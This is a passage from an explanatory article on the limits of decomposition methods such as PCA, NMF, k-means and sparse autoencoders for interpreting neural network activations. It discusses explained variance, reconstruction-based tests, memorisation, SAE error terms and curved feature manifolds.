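Low-variance directions are not necessarily important in general. In the experiment with two properties, the output depends on only two directions in the layer before it, so variation along all the others has no effect on the answers. The analyst would need to separate the 5% of variance that the hard property explains from a larger amount that probably has no effect, and the size of the variance does not show which part affects the answers.

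### Clusters explain most of the variance too

A high explained variance does not even show that activations are sums of components. K-means clustering, which replaces each sample with the average of its cluster, doesn't combine components at all. In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72 to 87% of the variance. This was similar to basic SAEs, although better SAEs exceeded 90%. (An earlier version of these results gave higher figures because it defined explained variance differently.)

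Using 16,000 clusters does not guarantee this result. The layers have 512 dimensions, and if the activations formed a round Gaussian cloud, information theory would limit 16,000 clusters to explaining about 4% of the variance. If nearly all the variance were spread equally over ten directions, the limit would be about 86%. The activations must therefore vary mostly along a few directions, gather in clumps, or both.

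Clustering can also hide how a network combines its variables. In the running example, k-means with four clusters explains all the variance, but it treats "d1 and d2 together" as its own cluster, unrelated to d1 or d2. K-means is still a useful baseline. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance and clustering explains 80%, at most the 10-point difference is evidence that combining components helped, and some of it may come from the SAE using more numbers per sample.

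### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

A more direct way to tell whether a remainder matters is to test the network without it, as Kitouni and colleagues did when they kept only the leading components. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with their reconstruction and compares the network's new output with its original output.

The running example shows why this can disagree with explained variance. PCA's first component explains 90% of the variance, but its reconstruction gives both neurons the same value in every sample. If the next layer subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, the result is always zero, and the network can no longer distinguish d1 from d2. If the next layer adds the two neurons instead, the result is exactly right in every sample, so losing the other 10% of the variance has no effect.

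Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *FACE* on two NMF methods for image classifiers, CRAFT and ICE. They used only images that ResNet-34 classified correctly, so any mistakes had to come from the reconstruction. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network classified only 40% of the images in the class "train" correctly. This was an especially bad case, and accuracy could not rise because it started at 100%. But the result shows that NMF can leave out information the network needs.

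Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty to the usual NMF objective:

½‖X − AD‖² + λ·KL(p‖q), with A ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

Here p is the network's predicted probabilities for the original activations, and q is its predicted probabilities for the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, which is zero only when the two predictions agree. The number λ sets how much matching the predictions counts relative to reconstructing the activations.

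The table gives their averages for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The method with the smallest reconstruction error changed the predictions most, and the one with the largest error changed them least. The order was not fully reversed in all six comparisons, but the method with the lowest reconstruction error never had the lowest divergence. Choosing a method by explained variance would therefore not have selected the one that best preserved the network's behaviour.

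FACE's low divergence is expected because the method optimises for it. Low divergence doesn't prove that FACE's factors are the network's real variables, because many sets of factors could preserve the same predictions. In images of grey-haired people, CRAFT's main factor highlighted the hair, ICE's highlighted the forehead and FACE's highlighted the face. Bhusal and colleagues read this as evidence that the network relies on facial features, but they would need to change those features in the images to confirm it.

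A reconstruction that preserves the output on one set of inputs may fail on another. Lampinen and colleagues describe work by Friedman and others in which a transformer that kept only the top principal components in part of its attention mechanism still performed well on familiar data, but not on harder tests. The missing components seem to have mattered only in the harder cases, so the test for noise should include unusual inputs.

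### What memorising networks lose

*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018), which shares two authors with Deep Feature Factorization, used a similar test to study memorisation. The researchers trained image networks on data after replacing some of the labels with random ones. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on their training data, but those with more random labels had to memorise more of it.

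The team took batches of 50 images from one class, replaced a layer's activations with an NMF reconstruction, and measured accuracy as the number of factors rose. In the deeper layers, networks that had memorised more needed more factors to reach the same accuracy. This is probably because a network that has learned what dogs have in common can represent them all in a similar way, whereas one that has memorised each dog separately can't. Networks trained entirely on random labels were an exception to the pattern across layers, because they seemed to memorise in earlier layers.

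PCA needed few components to restore good accuracy, even in networks that had memorised a lot, so it was less useful than NMF for distinguishing the networks. The extra loss under NMF therefore came largely from its non-negativity constraint and is not evidence that the activations needed that many separate directions.

The earlier figure with two limbs, each in one of two positions, shows how this can happen. Its four images are:

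(1,0,1,0), (1,0,0,1), (0,1,1,0), (0,1,0,1)

After centring, PCA reproduces all four images exactly with two components, one for each limb. NMF needs four factors because it cannot represent moving a limb as turning one pixel off and another on. NMF with three factors would therefore leave a remainder, even though PCA's two components account for all the data. Comparing the two methods at the same rank is a good way to check whether the non-negativity constraint causes the remainder.

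### What a larger dictionary leaves behind

If a remainder consists of rare components, a larger dictionary should gradually find them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far this holds for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of language models. For each activation x, they computed the error

e = x − SAE(x)

and used linear regression to predict e from x. They fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

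If the SAE has no direction for a component, that component stays in the error. When the component's direction overlaps little with the others, a weighted sum of the entries of x gives its strength, so linear regression on x can predict this part of the error. Errors that depend on which SAE components are active are harder to predict with linear regression.

The regressions explained 15 to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function of x explaining 70 to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error is far from random. The SAEs made activations about 10% too small on average, but correcting for this would not remove most of the predictable error, because the predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from x.

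As the SAEs grew, the linearly predictable part of the remainder shrank. At a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and seemed to fall somewhat in others. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains components that a larger SAE could still learn, while the unpredictable part contains fewer of them. Consistent with this, a new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and learned components that were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, and the unpredictable part may not stay constant in SAEs much larger than those tested.

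The unpredictable part of the remainder affects the language model's predictions. Adding either the predictable or the unpredictable part back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A slower method of choosing the SAE's coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part.

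This test would not work for PCA. If Xc is the centred data, PCA's error is

E = Xc(I − DᵀD)

where I is the identity matrix. This is an exact linear function of the activations, so regression would predict it perfectly whether it contained noise, rare components or anything else. The test would be more informative for NMF, whose constraint makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the activations.

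### When extra components go to a curve

Curved structure could explain why larger SAEs fail to find everything, but curvature does not always leave unexplained variance. If a variable such as the time of day moves the activation around a circle, PCA needs only two components to reproduce the circle, as in the modular addition networks.

An SAE can use a different component for each arc of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that larger SAEs could keep reducing their loss this way until they had dozens of components on a single circle. An analyst might then mistake one variable for dozens of concepts, and the SAE would have fewer components left for rarer variables.

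To work out how serious this could be, they assumed that the i-th most common variable occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that giving n components to one variable reduces its loss in proportion to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of variables found grows in proportion to the size N of the SAE. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for instance, ten times as many components would find only about seven times as many variables. In one simulation where only the most common variable was curved, an SAE with 100 million components found just 3 million variables, and the other 97 million components all represented the curve.

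It is unclear whether this happens in real language models, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of their variables. When the distance from the centre of the circle also varied, the SAEs soon stopped adding useful components, and the problem went away. Michaud and colleagues think that real networks may have this less harmful shape. Large groups of SAE directions with cosines close to 1 would be a sign of the harmful case, since directions for neighbouring arcs point almost the same way.

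A computation may leave no simple geometric trace. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step has a definite meaning, but PCA or NMF on the encrypted values would probably find nothing useful. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, partly because computing this way is slow. Still, failing to find a component for something is only weak evidence that the network isn't computing it.

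### From missed known components to unknown ones

When a method misses some components that researchers know about, it probably misses unknown ones too. PCA and NMF don't use labels, so whether a component has a name makes no difference to whether they find it. That depends on its variance, how often it appears and how much it overlaps with other components. If the unknown components are similar to the known ones in these respects, the method should miss them at about the same rate.

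Estimating that rate requires the known components to be a fair sample of all the components. Even then, a short list gives only a rough estimate. If a method finds 14 of 20 randomly chosen components, it could plausibly be recovering anywhere from 48 to 85% of all the components in the network. If it finds all 20, it could still be missing up to 14%.

Known components are rarely a random sample of all the components in a network. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on variables that are easy to detect. For example, suppose a network has 100 simple components, of which a method finds 90%, and 900 complex ones, of which it finds 10%. The method recovers 18% of all components, but it would recover about 82% of a list of 20 known components if 18 of them were simple.

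If the known components are easier to find than the rest, missing some of them is strong evidence that the method misses many others. But the test can also understate how well the method works. A list of human labels may include concepts that the network never represents, and failing to find those is not evidence of missing components. Choosing too low a rank can also cause misses. On the microprocessor, six factors could never have matched all 25 known signals, so we can't use the low score to estimate how many unknown signals a larger factorisation would miss.

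Researchers can make the sample fairer by choosing known variables before they see which ones the method finds, and by including some that are rare or hard to compute. They can also report recovery separately for common and rare variables, or for simple and complex ones. Synthetic data avoid the sampling problem, but the results may not apply to real networks.

Intervening on the components that a method found can't show whether the unexplained remainder matters, because other components may contribute to the same behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention can overwhelm those contributions and make one component look like the only cause.

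They suggest looking for gaps in behaviour instead. A researcher can list what the network can do, keep only the recovered components and see which abilities disappear. In the network with an easy and a hard property, this would immediately reveal that the first two principal components are not enough. Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so for language models this check can reveal that something is missing but can't confirm that the recovered components are complete.
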